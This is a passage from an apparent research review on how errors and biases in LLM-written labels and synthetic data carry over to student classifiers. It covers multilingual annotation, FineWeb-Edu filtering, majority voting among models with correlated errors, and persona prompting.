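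Using GPT-4's labels lowered the German student's score by 0.03 and the Spanish student's by 0.24, so the gap between the languages more than quadrupled. With about 300 test posts in each language, the German drop could be due to chance, but the Spanish drop is much too large for that. The Spanish student also scored well below GPT-4 itself, which suggests that it made errors beyond those it learned from the labels.

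GPT-4 mislabelled 438 posts, apparently all in Spanish. It labelled 223 of them "none" although they were about bots or malware. It also missed nearly all the spam posts, many of which came from a long Spanish thread about spreading messages through Facebook. A student model trained on such labels learns to associate the vocabulary of these posts with no crime. Mischinger and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's errors propagated to the student. This is very likely, although they did not count how often the two models made the same mistake on the same post.

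It is less clear that the Spanish language caused the problem. Most of the German posts were labelled "none", while the Spanish posts covered a wider range of crimes, so a labeller that overlooked crimes would lose far more accuracy in Spanish. In German, GPT-4 tended to make the opposite mistake, labelling posts as identity theft where the annotators saw no crime, for example in posts about collecting parcels anonymously. The annotators had disagreed among themselves about roughly a third of those posts.

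The researchers also repeated the experiment on English translations, and the students' scores were again 0.61 and 0.88. If the problem were only that GPT-4 interpreted Spanish less accurately, translating the text into English might have helped. But GPT-4 also produced the translations, so they could contain the same misreadings.

The breakdown by type of crime is less trustworthy than the overall scores. According to the paper, only 14 of the 303 Spanish test posts were about bots or malware, which is hard to reconcile with the 240 such posts that GPT-4 got wrong in the full set. Spanish and German also have enormous amounts of digital text, so the study cannot show what happens in a language with far less, such as Amharic, where GPT-4o's labels were no better than guesses.

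### The same commands in eight languages

*Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) compared classifiers on four tasks in Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Differences in content matter less here because two of the tasks used the same voice assistant commands in every language. One task was to sort the commands into 60 intents, such as setting an alarm, and the other was to sort them into 18 broader scenarios.

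GPT-4 and two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, each wrote a third of the synthetic training examples. The table shows accuracy on the 60 intents. The student is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, which did best of the three types of student on this task.

| Language | GPT-4, zero-shot | Student, human data | Student, LLM-written data | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72% | 89% | 62% | 27 |
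| Portuguese | 66% | 88% | 59% | 29 |
| French | 67% | 87% | 56% | 31 |
| German | 66% | 86% | 58% | 28 |
| Hindi | 66% | 86% | 59% | 27 |
| Italian | 68% | 86% | 57% | 29 |
| Spanish | 66% | 85% | 61% | 24 |
| Arabic | 60% | 81% | 51% | 30 |

The student models were much less accurate in every language when trained on LLM-written data instead of human data, and the losses were similar across languages. English lost as much as Hindi and more than Spanish. The gap between English and Arabic was already 8 points with human data and grew to 11 with LLM-written data. Part of the overall loss probably comes from style, because the human training data came from the same collection as the test commands, whereas the LLMs wrote theirs from a short description of the task.

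In the paper's averages, the gap between languages seems smaller with LLM-written training data for two of the three models. Across the four tasks, the average gap between the best and worst language was 23 points for BERT trained on human data and 12 points for BERT trained on LLM-written data. For logistic regression, a simpler classifier, the gaps were 29 and 17 points. For the Qwen student, the gap was 17 points with either kind of data.

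Those averages depend heavily on two small human datasets, one with about 1,800 tweets per language and the other with 860 Bible verses. Training on the verses was erratic, with BERT scoring 77% in English but 35% in Italian. The pattern was reversed on the voice-assistant tasks, which had 12,000 human examples per language. BERT's gap there was 9 points for intents and 4 for scenarios with human data, but 16 and 7 with LLM-written data.

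One odd result also inflates the average for logistic regression. Trained on human data, it sorted Arabic commands into 60 intents with 74% accuracy and Hindi ones with 83%, but sorted the same commands into 18 scenarios with only 58% and 55% accuracy. Vajjala and Shimangaud suggest that the model that converts each text into numbers handles some languages poorly. That would not explain why the same texts were so much harder to sort into fewer categories, so a fault in those runs seems at least as likely.

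LLM-written data did help in one case. On Hindi tweets with three possible sentiments, students scored 33% to 41% when trained on human data, which is close to guessing, and 38% to 47% when trained on LLM-written data. GPT-4 scored 62% without any training on the task. The human training data was probably flawed or a poor match for the test. Replacing bad human labels with synthetic ones can narrow a language gap, even if good human labels would narrow it further.

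### How a student can beat the LLM that wrote its data

*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that models simply inherit the weaknesses of the LLM that generated their training data. The researchers had Llama-3-70B write training examples in 11 languages and used them to improve smaller models. They compared the smaller models' labels on real texts with Llama-3-70B's zero-shot labels. With as few as 50 examples, the smaller models matched or beat Llama-3-70B on average. The table shows the smaller models' average advantage when trained on all the examples.

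| Small model | Low-resource languages | English and German |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on the examples | 13 points | 5 to 6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with some of the examples in its prompt | 15 points | 9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the examples | 18 points | 11 points |

The low-resource languages were Azerbaijani, Romanian, Slovenian, Telugu and Welsh. Several have far more digital text than Amharic or Tigrigna. The result is still surprising, because if students could only copy their LLM, they should have done worst in the languages where it was weakest.

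Writing an example can be easier for an LLM than labelling one. It needs only one ordinary phrasing to write a Welsh request for a weather forecast, but to label Welsh requests it has to interpret whatever phrasing people use and choose between similar categories. A student model trained on hundreds of simple examples may then label real requests better than the LLM does, particularly if its pretraining included some Welsh. XLM-RoBERTa, the student in this experiment, was pretrained on text in about 100 languages.

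The students also had extra information in this comparison. Llama-3-70B's prompt for writing examples included real examples written by people and an explanation of each category based on them, but its prompt for labelling texts gave only the category names. For the intent task, these were terse phrases such as "datetime convert" and "calendar remove", and the prompt asked for the "topic" of the sentence. The students learned what such phrases meant from the generated examples, so some of their advantage came indirectly from the human examples, and a better labelling prompt might have reduced it.

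This would fit the pattern across tasks. Most of the small models' average advantage came from intents, where they beat Llama-3-70B by up to 40 points in the low-resource languages and 30 in English and German. On topics, their gain in low- and medium-resource languages was at most 5 points. On sentiment, where "positive" and "negative" need little explanation, XLM-RoBERTa came close to Llama-3-70B in the low-resource languages but remained about 5 points behind it in English and German.

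Pecher and colleagues also trained student models on human data, which is the most important comparison for a language gap. With up to about 100 examples, XLM-RoBERTa did equally well on human and LLM data. With 400, human data was ahead by up to 10 points in low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5 in English and German. So in low-resource languages, the students gained the most over the LLM but also lost the most from not having human data. The researchers attribute the loss to a lack of variety in the LLM's examples.

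### Why higher accuracy can hide inherited bias

A classifier trained on an LLM's labels can be much more accurate than the LLM and still inherit a bias from it, because training cancels out scattered mistakes but not those tied to a particular word. Suppose an LLM mislabels 300 of 1,000 Swahili posts, 60 of them because it treats a harmless slang word as an insult. A classifier that corrected the 240 scattered mistakes would be 94% accurate, compared with 70% for the LLM, but it would still mislabel the 60 posts that use the slang word.

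The bias takes another form when the LLM writes the examples. The LLM might use the slang word only in hateful posts, or it might write every post in the standard variety of the language. In the second case, the student model would have to classify posts containing the slang without having trained on any.

Pecher and colleagues did not test for either problem. They measured accuracy on sentiment, topics, intents and sarcasm, but did not compare dialects or groups of speakers. Their topic and intent tests used the same content in each language, which makes the scores easier to compare but leaves out subjects and expressions specific to one community.

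### Bad labels in Fongbe

One might expect an LLM's examples to help more in languages it writes better. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) tested this with two West African languages. Hausa has about 58 million speakers, and earlier studies found that LLMs handle it fairly well. Fongbe has about 2.3 million, mostly in Benin, and LLMs often get its tone marks wrong, which can change the meaning of a word.

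Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote labelled sentences for two tasks. One was finding dates and the names of people, places and organisations, and the other was identifying each word's part of speech. The researchers added these sentences to existing human data and trained a classifier built on a model adapted to African languages.

| Task | Language | Human-labelled sentences | LLM-written sentences added | Score before | Score after |
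|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Hausa | 5,716 | 2 | 85.05 | 84.81 |
| Names | Fongbe | 4,343 | 492 | 84.17 | 82.36 |
| Parts of speech | Hausa | 753 | 490 | 91.86 | 91.81 |
| Parts of speech | Fongbe | 810 | 499 | 85.42 | 85.75 |

Adjovi and colleagues conclude that the quality of an LLM's writing does not predict whether its data will help. Their evidence is thin. Gemini mostly failed to produce usable Hausa sentences for the first task, and only two went into the training data, so the first row is barely a test of their conclusion. The only real test in Hausa showed a change of 0.05 points. Each figure is an average of only two training runs.

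The drop in Fongbe is more informative. LLM-written sentences made up only a tenth of the training data for finding names, yet they lowered the score by 1.8 points. In a sample of 50 of these sentences, about 30% marked the start or end of names inconsistently, 60% had missing or misplaced tone marks in the names, and 25% contained invented names that broke Fongbe conventions. A student model trained on these sentences learns false rules about what a Fongbe name looks like.

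Tone marks were wrong about as often in the sentences for the second task, but a noun with the wrong tone mark is still a noun. A person familiar with Fongbe judged more than 80% of the part-of-speech labels plausible. Gemini wrote separate sentences for each task, although the paper describes the two outcomes as opposite effects of the same synthetic data. The safer conclusion is that an LLM's weakness in a language harms the student when it corrupts what the student has to learn.

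### A Bangla dataset without a student

Many synthetic datasets in low-resource languages appear without any test of this kind. In *BETA-Labeling for Multilingual Dataset Construction in Low-Resource IR*, Hasan, Rain and colleagues (2026) built one from 6,908 Bangla texts about literature, history and culture. They chose material such as idioms, poems and descriptions of traditions because its meaning often depends on context. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Llama 3.3 labelled each text independently. A further step checked whether the labels fitted the text's meaning, and a majority vote decided the final label. People then reviewed the labels' quality.

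The paper does not report how often the reviewers agreed with the LLMs, and the researchers did not train a classifier on the resulting labels. They ask how reliably LLMs label Bangla but answer with machine translation scores, which do not measure labeling reliability. Anyone using the dataset therefore has little basis for estimating how many labels are wrong or whether the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of text.

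The researchers also asked whether a dataset made in one language could be reused in others through translation. They had LLMs translate the texts between Bangla, English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and concluded that too much implied meaning was lost. Some of their evidence is doubtful. One measure, which counts the words two texts share, was close to zero in almost every test of translation into Chinese, whatever the source language. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would give this result even for an excellent translation. Hasan, Rain and colleagues may still be right about poems and idioms, but they did not check whether the labels remained correct after translation.

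### How one LLM's scores came to filter the web

The largest known example of inherited labels involves the text used to train LLMs. Developers collect far more web pages than they want to use, and many now use a classifier to choose the good ones. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular version of this method from the AI company Hugging Face.

Llama-3-70B scored 460,000 English web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, under instructions that emphasized material suitable for younger pupils. A small model trained on 410,000 of those scores then rated all of FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens. Pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens. This filtering removed about nine tenths of the text, of which Llama-3-70B had read only a tiny fraction.

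The filter worked well by the usual standard. A test model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, compared with 33% for one trained on the same amount of FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

Penedo and colleagues calculated the small model's F1 score of 82% against Llama-3-70B's scores for the remaining 50,000 pages. It therefore measures how closely the small model matched Llama-3-70B, including any errors.

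The FineWeb-Edu filter favoured pages about education, history and culture, and removed a larger share of those about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on the filtered data were better at predicting the text of Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse at predicting tweets in African-American English. They were also worse on Reddit and other informal sources, so the tweet result is not evidence of a bias against African-American English in particular. But a filter that favours formal writing still leaves the next model with less training text in dialects that people mostly write informally.

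Style seems to affect the scores directly, and it can matter more than the facts on a page. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style? (2026)* found that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style could raise its score enough to pass this type of filter.

Penedo and colleagues examined FineWeb-Edu for social bias by looking at which words appeared near terms for gender, religion and age. They checked only groups that English-speaking countries recognise as needing protection. That was reasonable for an English dataset, but other developers soon applied the method to other languages.

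For its Arabic model, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) used the FineWeb-Edu prompt in English and in an Arabic translation, and trained its own filter on 100,000 LLM-scored samples. A test model trained on the pages this filter selected did better than one trained on the output of a simpler filter. For Romanian, *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 100 texts to choose the best LLM annotator. Fifty were Romanian texts scored by hand, and the other 50 were translated FineWeb-Edu pages that kept their scores from the English filter. Half of the gold labels were therefore synthetic, which would have favored an LLM that shared the English filter's preferences.

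### From English pages to more than 100 languages

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, went further and reused the English filter itself. The chain has five steps:

1. Llama-3-70B scores English pages for educational value.
2. A small English model learns to reproduce the scores.
3. Another LLM, Qwen3-32B, translates about five million pages from 100 languages into English.
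4. The small English model scores the translations.
5. A multilingual model learns to predict those scores from the pages in their original languages, along with about a million English pages.

The multilingual filter then keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pages in each language. No Basque or Assamese speaker has to score any pages, which makes the method easy to extend to more languages. It also means that a preference of Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, could still shape the data for models trained in late 2026, long after better LLMs had replaced it.

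Taking the top tenth of each language separately offers some protection, because Assamese keeps its share of the data even if poor translation lowers the scores of all Assamese pages by the same amount. But if the filter gives higher scores to pages written in the style of an English encyclopedia, it would still select the Assamese pages that most resemble one.

Sabolčec and colleagues tested whether the filter worked in languages with few benchmarks by having an LLM write encyclopedia articles in several of them. The filter scored these articles above ordinary web pages, even in Basque, but it might favour encyclopedia articles for their style. For languages outside the 100 used in training, they compared the filter's scores with those of three LLMs and found a positive correlation in all but two comparisons. But those LLMs used almost the same instructions as Llama-3-70B had. Both tests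 show that the English standard had carried over to other languages, but not whether it was a good standard for them.

### Testing the filter for cultural bias

Sabolčec and colleagues also looked for cultural bias, which few developers of such filters have done. They trained LLMs on the pages their filter selected and tested the models' knowledge of different places. They compared their filter with the multilingual one from *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026), which was trained on examples of good text in each language instead of translated pages. They also tried a version of their own filter trained only on English pages.

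The first test used INCLUDE, a set of questions about regional knowledge, and separate 1-billion-parameter models for Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The average scores were 36.0% for the new filter and 35.3% for each of the other two. The new filter scored about 2 points lower than the comparison filter in Chinese and higher in the other three languages.

The second test used CulturalBench, a set of questions about cultures around the world, and a model with 8 billion parameters. Smaller models' scores on it were too unstable to use. The paper gives percentages for four countries but not the number of questions about each. The percentages fit 59 questions about China, 53 about Japan, 14 about France and 25 about Brazil, or multiples of these numbers. Assuming the smallest counts, the models answered the following numbers of questions correctly.

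| Training data in the final phase | China (59) | Japan (53) | France (14) | Brazil (25) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before this phase) | 29 | 36 | 9 | 10 | 57.6% |
| Comparison filter | 32 | 42 | 9 | 9 | 61.4% |
| New filter, trained on all languages | 34 | 38 | 8 | 10 | 61.6% |
| New filter, trained only on English | 31 | 39 | 8 | 9 | 59.3% |

The new filter and the comparison filter scored almost the same overall. The English-only version scored 2.3 points lower, which could mean that a filter needs to be trained on pages in other languages to score them fairly. The difference could also be chance, and the paper gives no margin of error. A single answer changes the French score by 7 points, and across the four countries the English-only version answered 87 questions correctly and the full version 90. Even if the whole benchmark had 1,000 questions, 2.3 points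 would be only 23 answers.

The filters also could do only limited harm, because each selected just the last 63 billion training tokens, less than 1% of the total, after the 8-billion-parameter model had already trained on 9.5 trillion. But developers often save their best data for this final phase because it has an unusually large effect, and here it raised the overall score by up to 4 points. A filter that selected all the training data could have a different effect on what a model knows about Brazil or Japan.

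A comparison between two filters also cannot reveal a bias they share. If both discarded most pages about local festivals because those pages are chatty and full of advertisements, models trained on either selection would know equally little about festivals, and their scores would match. Comparing a filter with unfiltered data can reveal such a bias, and the paper makes this comparison for INCLUDE. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.2% when trained on pages chosen by the new filter and 38.0% when trained on pages that no such classifier had selected, so filtering did no visible damage to regional knowledge. There is no equivalent result for CulturalBench.

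The paper concludes that adapting the filter to other languages adds no regional or cultural bias, provided that the English filter and the underlying language model are themselves unbiased. The researchers describe the English prompt as culturally neutral, but the task was to rate whether a page suits a school curriculum, so the labels depend on Llama-3-70B's judgment of what belongs in one. The English filter is already documented as favoring certain topics and Wikipedia's style. Native speakers would have to read samples of both the pages the filter kept and those it discarded to find out how this affects the Assamese data.

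## Does a more varied set of annotators remove the bias?

Using several annotators removes mistakes that they make independently, but LLMs from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A vote among LLMs usually produces better labels than the average model, but often worse ones than the best model. Asking one LLM to answer as different kinds of people creates disagreements that mostly don't match those between real groups. People from the community concerned may understand a text better than an LLM does, but a majority vote can easily discard their labels.

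### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three LLMs label posts as "hateful" or "harmless", each is right on 80% of posts, and a project keeps the majority label. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of posts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). The majority label is then right on 89.6% of posts.

Now suppose all three mislabel the same 15% of posts, for example because each treats "finna" as a sign of hate. To be 80% accurate overall, each LLM must label 94.1% of the other posts correctly (80 / 85). If their remaining errors are independent, the vote gets 99.0% of those posts right, which makes it 84.2% accurate overall. Adding more LLMs with the same fault cannot raise the vote's accuracy above 85%.

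| Number of LLMs voting | All errors independent | Same 15% of posts wrong for every LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | Just under 85% |

In the right-hand column, shared errors make up three quarters of a single LLM's mistakes but about 95% of the mistakes that remain after a three-way vote. Voting therefore mainly removes scattered errors, which harm a student classifier least because, with enough training data, it averages most of them out.

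Real errors usually fall between these two cases. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of LLM trading signals, proves for a simple model that a three-way vote becomes less accurate as errors become more correlated, until it is no better than one voter. In its data, the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, and their vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if the errors had been independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves a related result. If the average correlation stays above zero as voters are added, the random variation in the share of correct votes levels off instead of shrinking towards zero.

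### LLMs from different companies share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

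Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Strong models may share errors because they fail mostly on hard questions that have one especially plausible wrong answer. Replacing weak models in the vote with strong ones should still improve the labels, but the strong models' errors may be less independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

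Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlations among human forecasters were typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Some of the correlation between the LLMs comes from Spiro's measure of error, the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because only the outcome would vary. The comparison with people is therefore fair only if the earlier research measured error the same way on similar questions.

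Neither Kim and colleagues nor Spiro tested text labelling in languages other than English, so their results can't show whether shared errors are more or less common in low-resource languages. Such errors could be more common if every model learned from the same few websites, or less common if the models mostly guessed.

### Nine LLMs with the value of two votes

The test closest to ordinary labelling is *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by Kohli (2026). Nine LLMs from seven companies labelled three English datasets. In two of them, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct.

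Kohli then calculated how many independent voters would be worth as much as the nine LLMs:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of LLMs and φ ("phi") is the average correlation between their errors. On the first dataset, MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine LLMs were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of LLMs would be worth only about 2.6.

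| Dataset | Vote of nine LLMs | Best single LLM | Vote if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |

The comparison with the best LLM is slightly unfair to voting, because a project needs gold labels to find out which LLM is best. On MNLI, the vote was about 4.5 points more accurate than the nine LLMs were on average. For a project with no gold labels, that may be a worthwhile gain.

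Choosing LLMs from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. The three pairs with the most closely correlated errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. The models also tended to make the same kind of error on MNLI. When all nine were wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the gold labels were.

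Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine LLMs were still worth only 2.67 votes.

Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as panels of models. That comparison favours people, because the same crowd supplied both the panels and the correct answers. If most of the crowd misunderstood a sentence, the misunderstanding became the gold label and didn't count as an error.

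Complete agreement among the LLMs also did not guarantee a correct label. All nine gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Independent voters would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. A project that sent only disputed labels to people would leave these errors in its training data.

### Where voting has helped

Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) make a more optimistic case for voting. Their review, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describes classifiers trained on the majority labels of three LLMs. These classifiers performed about as well as classifiers trained on human labels, and better than each of the three LLMs.

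The original study, *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* by Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), tested the detection of loaded wording in English news sentences. Three small open models labelled each sentence, given eight similar examples with human labels. The researchers trained one RoBERTa model on about 34,000 majority labels and compared it with another trained on about 3,000 human labels from the BABE dataset.

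The table gives Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect labelling and 0 for labelling no better than chance. BASIL is a second dataset that neither classifier was trained on.

| Source of the labels tested | BABE | BASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Each LLM alone | 0.569 to 0.614 | Not tested |
| Vote of the three LLMs | 0.639 | Not tested |
| Student trained on the vote | 0.662 | 0.205 |
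| Classifier trained on human labels | 0.678 | 0.174 |

The student clearly improved on its labellers and came close to the classifier trained on human labels. It beat that classifier on BASIL, though both scored poorly there. However, the student had over ten times as much training data as the classifier. When the researchers cut the student's training set to 3,000 sentences, its score on BABE fell to 0.638.

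However, Horych and colleagues didn't train a student on just one LLM's labels. Such a student can outperform the LLM that labelled its data by averaging out that LLM's random errors, so it is unclear how much the vote contributed.

They had chosen voting partly to limit the LLMs' social biases. In a relevant test, they replaced the name of one minority group or religion with another, which should not affect whether a sentence is loaded. The student gave the expected label in 85.2% of cases, compared with 89.5% for the classifier trained on human labels. The researchers trained the two classifiers on different sentences, and each only once, so the LLM labels may not be the cause of the difference. But even with voting, the student's labels evidently still sometimes depended on which group a sentence mentioned.

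Voting helped in two other studies. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), combining several LLMs' labels by majority vote raised their agreement with individual people by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, and combining the human labels instead raised it by 0.08. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that a vote among three LLMs generally agreed better with human majority labels on harmful posts about US elections, especially when the models came from different families. Adding two more LLMs slightly reduced agreement.

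These gains make sense when models make different errors. Kath and colleagues describe research by Zhang in which older models such as Flan-T5 labelled too few texts as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat labelled too many. A vote that balanced the two kinds of model could cancel some of these errors.

But the models sometimes share the same bias. Kotte found that Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5 each underestimated the share of tweets opposing abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points and labelled too many tweets as neutral. A vote among them would be unlikely to correct this. Dialect would pose the same problem, since all 19 models in Törnberg's audit rated AAE texts as less professional than SAE ones. Outside English, Fu and Liu's three-model vote beat the best of the three models in only two of ten tests.

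### Checking labels with a second LLM

Many projects have a second LLM check the labels instead of taking a vote. If both LLMs make the same mistakes, the labels will score too high.

In the earlier example, two LLMs are each 80% accurate and share errors on 15% of posts. They would agree on 90.6% of posts, including those that both mislabel. A project that treated the second LLM's labels as correct would therefore report 90.6% accuracy for the first. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 68% of posts, and the project would underestimate the first LLM's accuracy. High agreement may mean that the labels are good or that the two models share a bias.

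Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this weakness. They used several leading LLMs to label documents in 57 languages, then trained a family of small models on the labels to describe web pages for use in LLM training. The largest had an agreement score of 0.779 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 3,000 test documents, higher than some much bigger models, and the team used it to label more than three billion documents.

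Leading LLMs produced both the training labels and the test labels. Idahl and colleagues warn that these LLMs may share biases that only a comparison with human labels would reveal. They add that LLM judges vary in reliability across languages and that the study's samples for individual languages may be too small to detect this. A user therefore can't infer from the score of 0.779 how good the labels are in Finnish or Thai.

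### Asking one LLM to play different people

A cheaper way to seek variety is persona prompting, which means telling an LLM to answer as, say, a young Black woman or an older conservative man. A project can then collect labels from any number of imaginary annotators. In Hasan and colleagues' Bangla test, changing the persona altered up to 31% of the labels, but this variety is useful only if the new labels resemble those the people described would give.

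Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, using about 136,000 hate-speech labels from some 8,000 people. For each label, they gave an LLM called Solar the annotator's age, gender, race, religion and other details, and asked it to label the same post. They then compared how groups of annotators labeled posts about particular targets, such as how Christians and non-Christians judged posts about bisexual people. They define "bias" as a consistent difference between groups, without treating either group's labels as correct.

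People's labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations of annotator and target, while the personas' labels differed in only 65. Both differed in 36 combinations, but the direction and strength of the differences in people were almost uncorrelated with those in the personas (−0.105). For example, the simulated Christians flagged much less hate against bisexual people than the other personas did. Three other LLMs gave similar results. All four models were small and are now old, so newer ones may imitate people better.

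Other models exaggerate differences instead of missing them. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, used the same dataset but left out ratings of "unsure". They calculated kappa between the majority labels of two human groups, then between the labels an LLM gave when it played a member of each group.

| Groups compared | People | Llama 3.1 | Nemo | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.649 | 0.258 | 0.678 | 0.135 |
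| White and Black | 0.760 | 0.512 | 0.707 | 0.262 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.645 | 0.000 | 0.673 | 0.301 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.812 | 0.209 | 0.328 | 0.395 |
| Straight and gay | 0.863 | 0.550 | 0.884 | 0.292 |

With Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, the personas for every pair of groups disagreed much more than the real groups did. Llama's kappa of zero for Christians and atheists means the two personas agreed no more often than chance would predict. This could happen if one persona gave every comment the same label.

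Nemo's numbers are close to the human ones except on political ideology, where the comparison used only 96 comments. But similar numbers don't show that Nemo reproduced the real disagreements. For example, men and women might disagree about 15 comments in 100, while the male and female personas disagree about 15 different ones.

Piot and Parapar also tested whether personas reacted differently to attacks on their own group, and whether a persona could predict how another group would judge a comment. No model matched people consistently on all three tests. Llama 3.1 came closest overall on the prediction test.

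The broader evidence for persona prompting is mixed at best. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found that personas improved hate-speech classification but did not match the people they represented, and that the models flagged too much with or without personas. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that persona prompting often failed for the groups it was meant to represent.

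More detailed personas aren't necessarily better. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that adding demographic attributes to the prompt could reduce agreement with people. It also cites evidence that individuals often differ from each other more than demographic groups do, which may explain why these attributes predict so little. Kath and colleagues describe an experiment by Yao that gave GPT-3.5 a person's psychological traits instead. F1 rose by 1.5% to 4.4%, but up to 9% of labels flipped when the traits conflicted with the content of the message.

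### Predicting a group's average view

An LLM may be more useful for estimating what a group thinks on average. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs what percentage of men, women or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. For each of 120 comments, they compared the estimates with ratings from at least 50 members of the group. A single LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' own ratings.

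A biased LLM can estimate a group's opinion better than a few of its members can, because a small sample is noisy. Suppose 30% of a group would call a comment toxic. One member's yes or no is an estimate of 100% or 0%, with an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Averaging five members' answers reduces the error to 0.042. An LLM that estimates 50% is 20 points too high, but its squared error is 0.04, slightly lower than that of the five people. With six people the error is 0.035, and it keeps falling as more people answer. Asking the LLM again barely helps, because it gives nearly the same number.

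Amin and colleagues divide an annotator's consistent error into representation bias, which comes from a distorted picture of the group, and processing bias, which comes from turning that picture into a judgement. In their example, an older person estimating how Generation Z would judge the slang word "slay" may be thinking mainly of the few young people they know, which is representation bias. They may also remember a young person using the word but take it as violent instead of admiring, which is processing bias.

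The researchers argue that the two parts often reinforce each other in people, because someone who knows few members of a group is also more likely to misread them. In an LLM they may be more separate, since knowledge of groups comes mostly from the original training text, while later training and the prompt shape how the model answers. The experiments did not measure the two parts separately, so this explanation of the results is plausible but unconfirmed.

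Developers can reduce processing bias by changing the prompt, but a clearer question doesn't supply knowledge the model never acquired about speakers of a low-resource language such as Tigrigna. Amin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In a second dataset, the LLM's error grew as groups became more specific, and it was generally larger for less common racial groups. People also outperformed most LLMs at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently.

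The study also tested averages of different LLMs' estimates. Mixing models from different families reduced error modestly, but the mixtures were often still worse than the best single model.

### Whose judgement should define the gold label?

Comparing LLMs with people assumes that the right people have defined the correct answer, and who those people are depends on what the label is meant to record. If the question is whether "I saw his ass yesterday" contains an insult, fluent AAE speakers know what the phrase means, and an annotator who takes it literally is mistaken. If the question is whether a post would hurt the people it targets, the label should measure their reactions. Whether a post breaks a platform's rules also depends on what the rules say, so a member of the targeted group can't always settle it.

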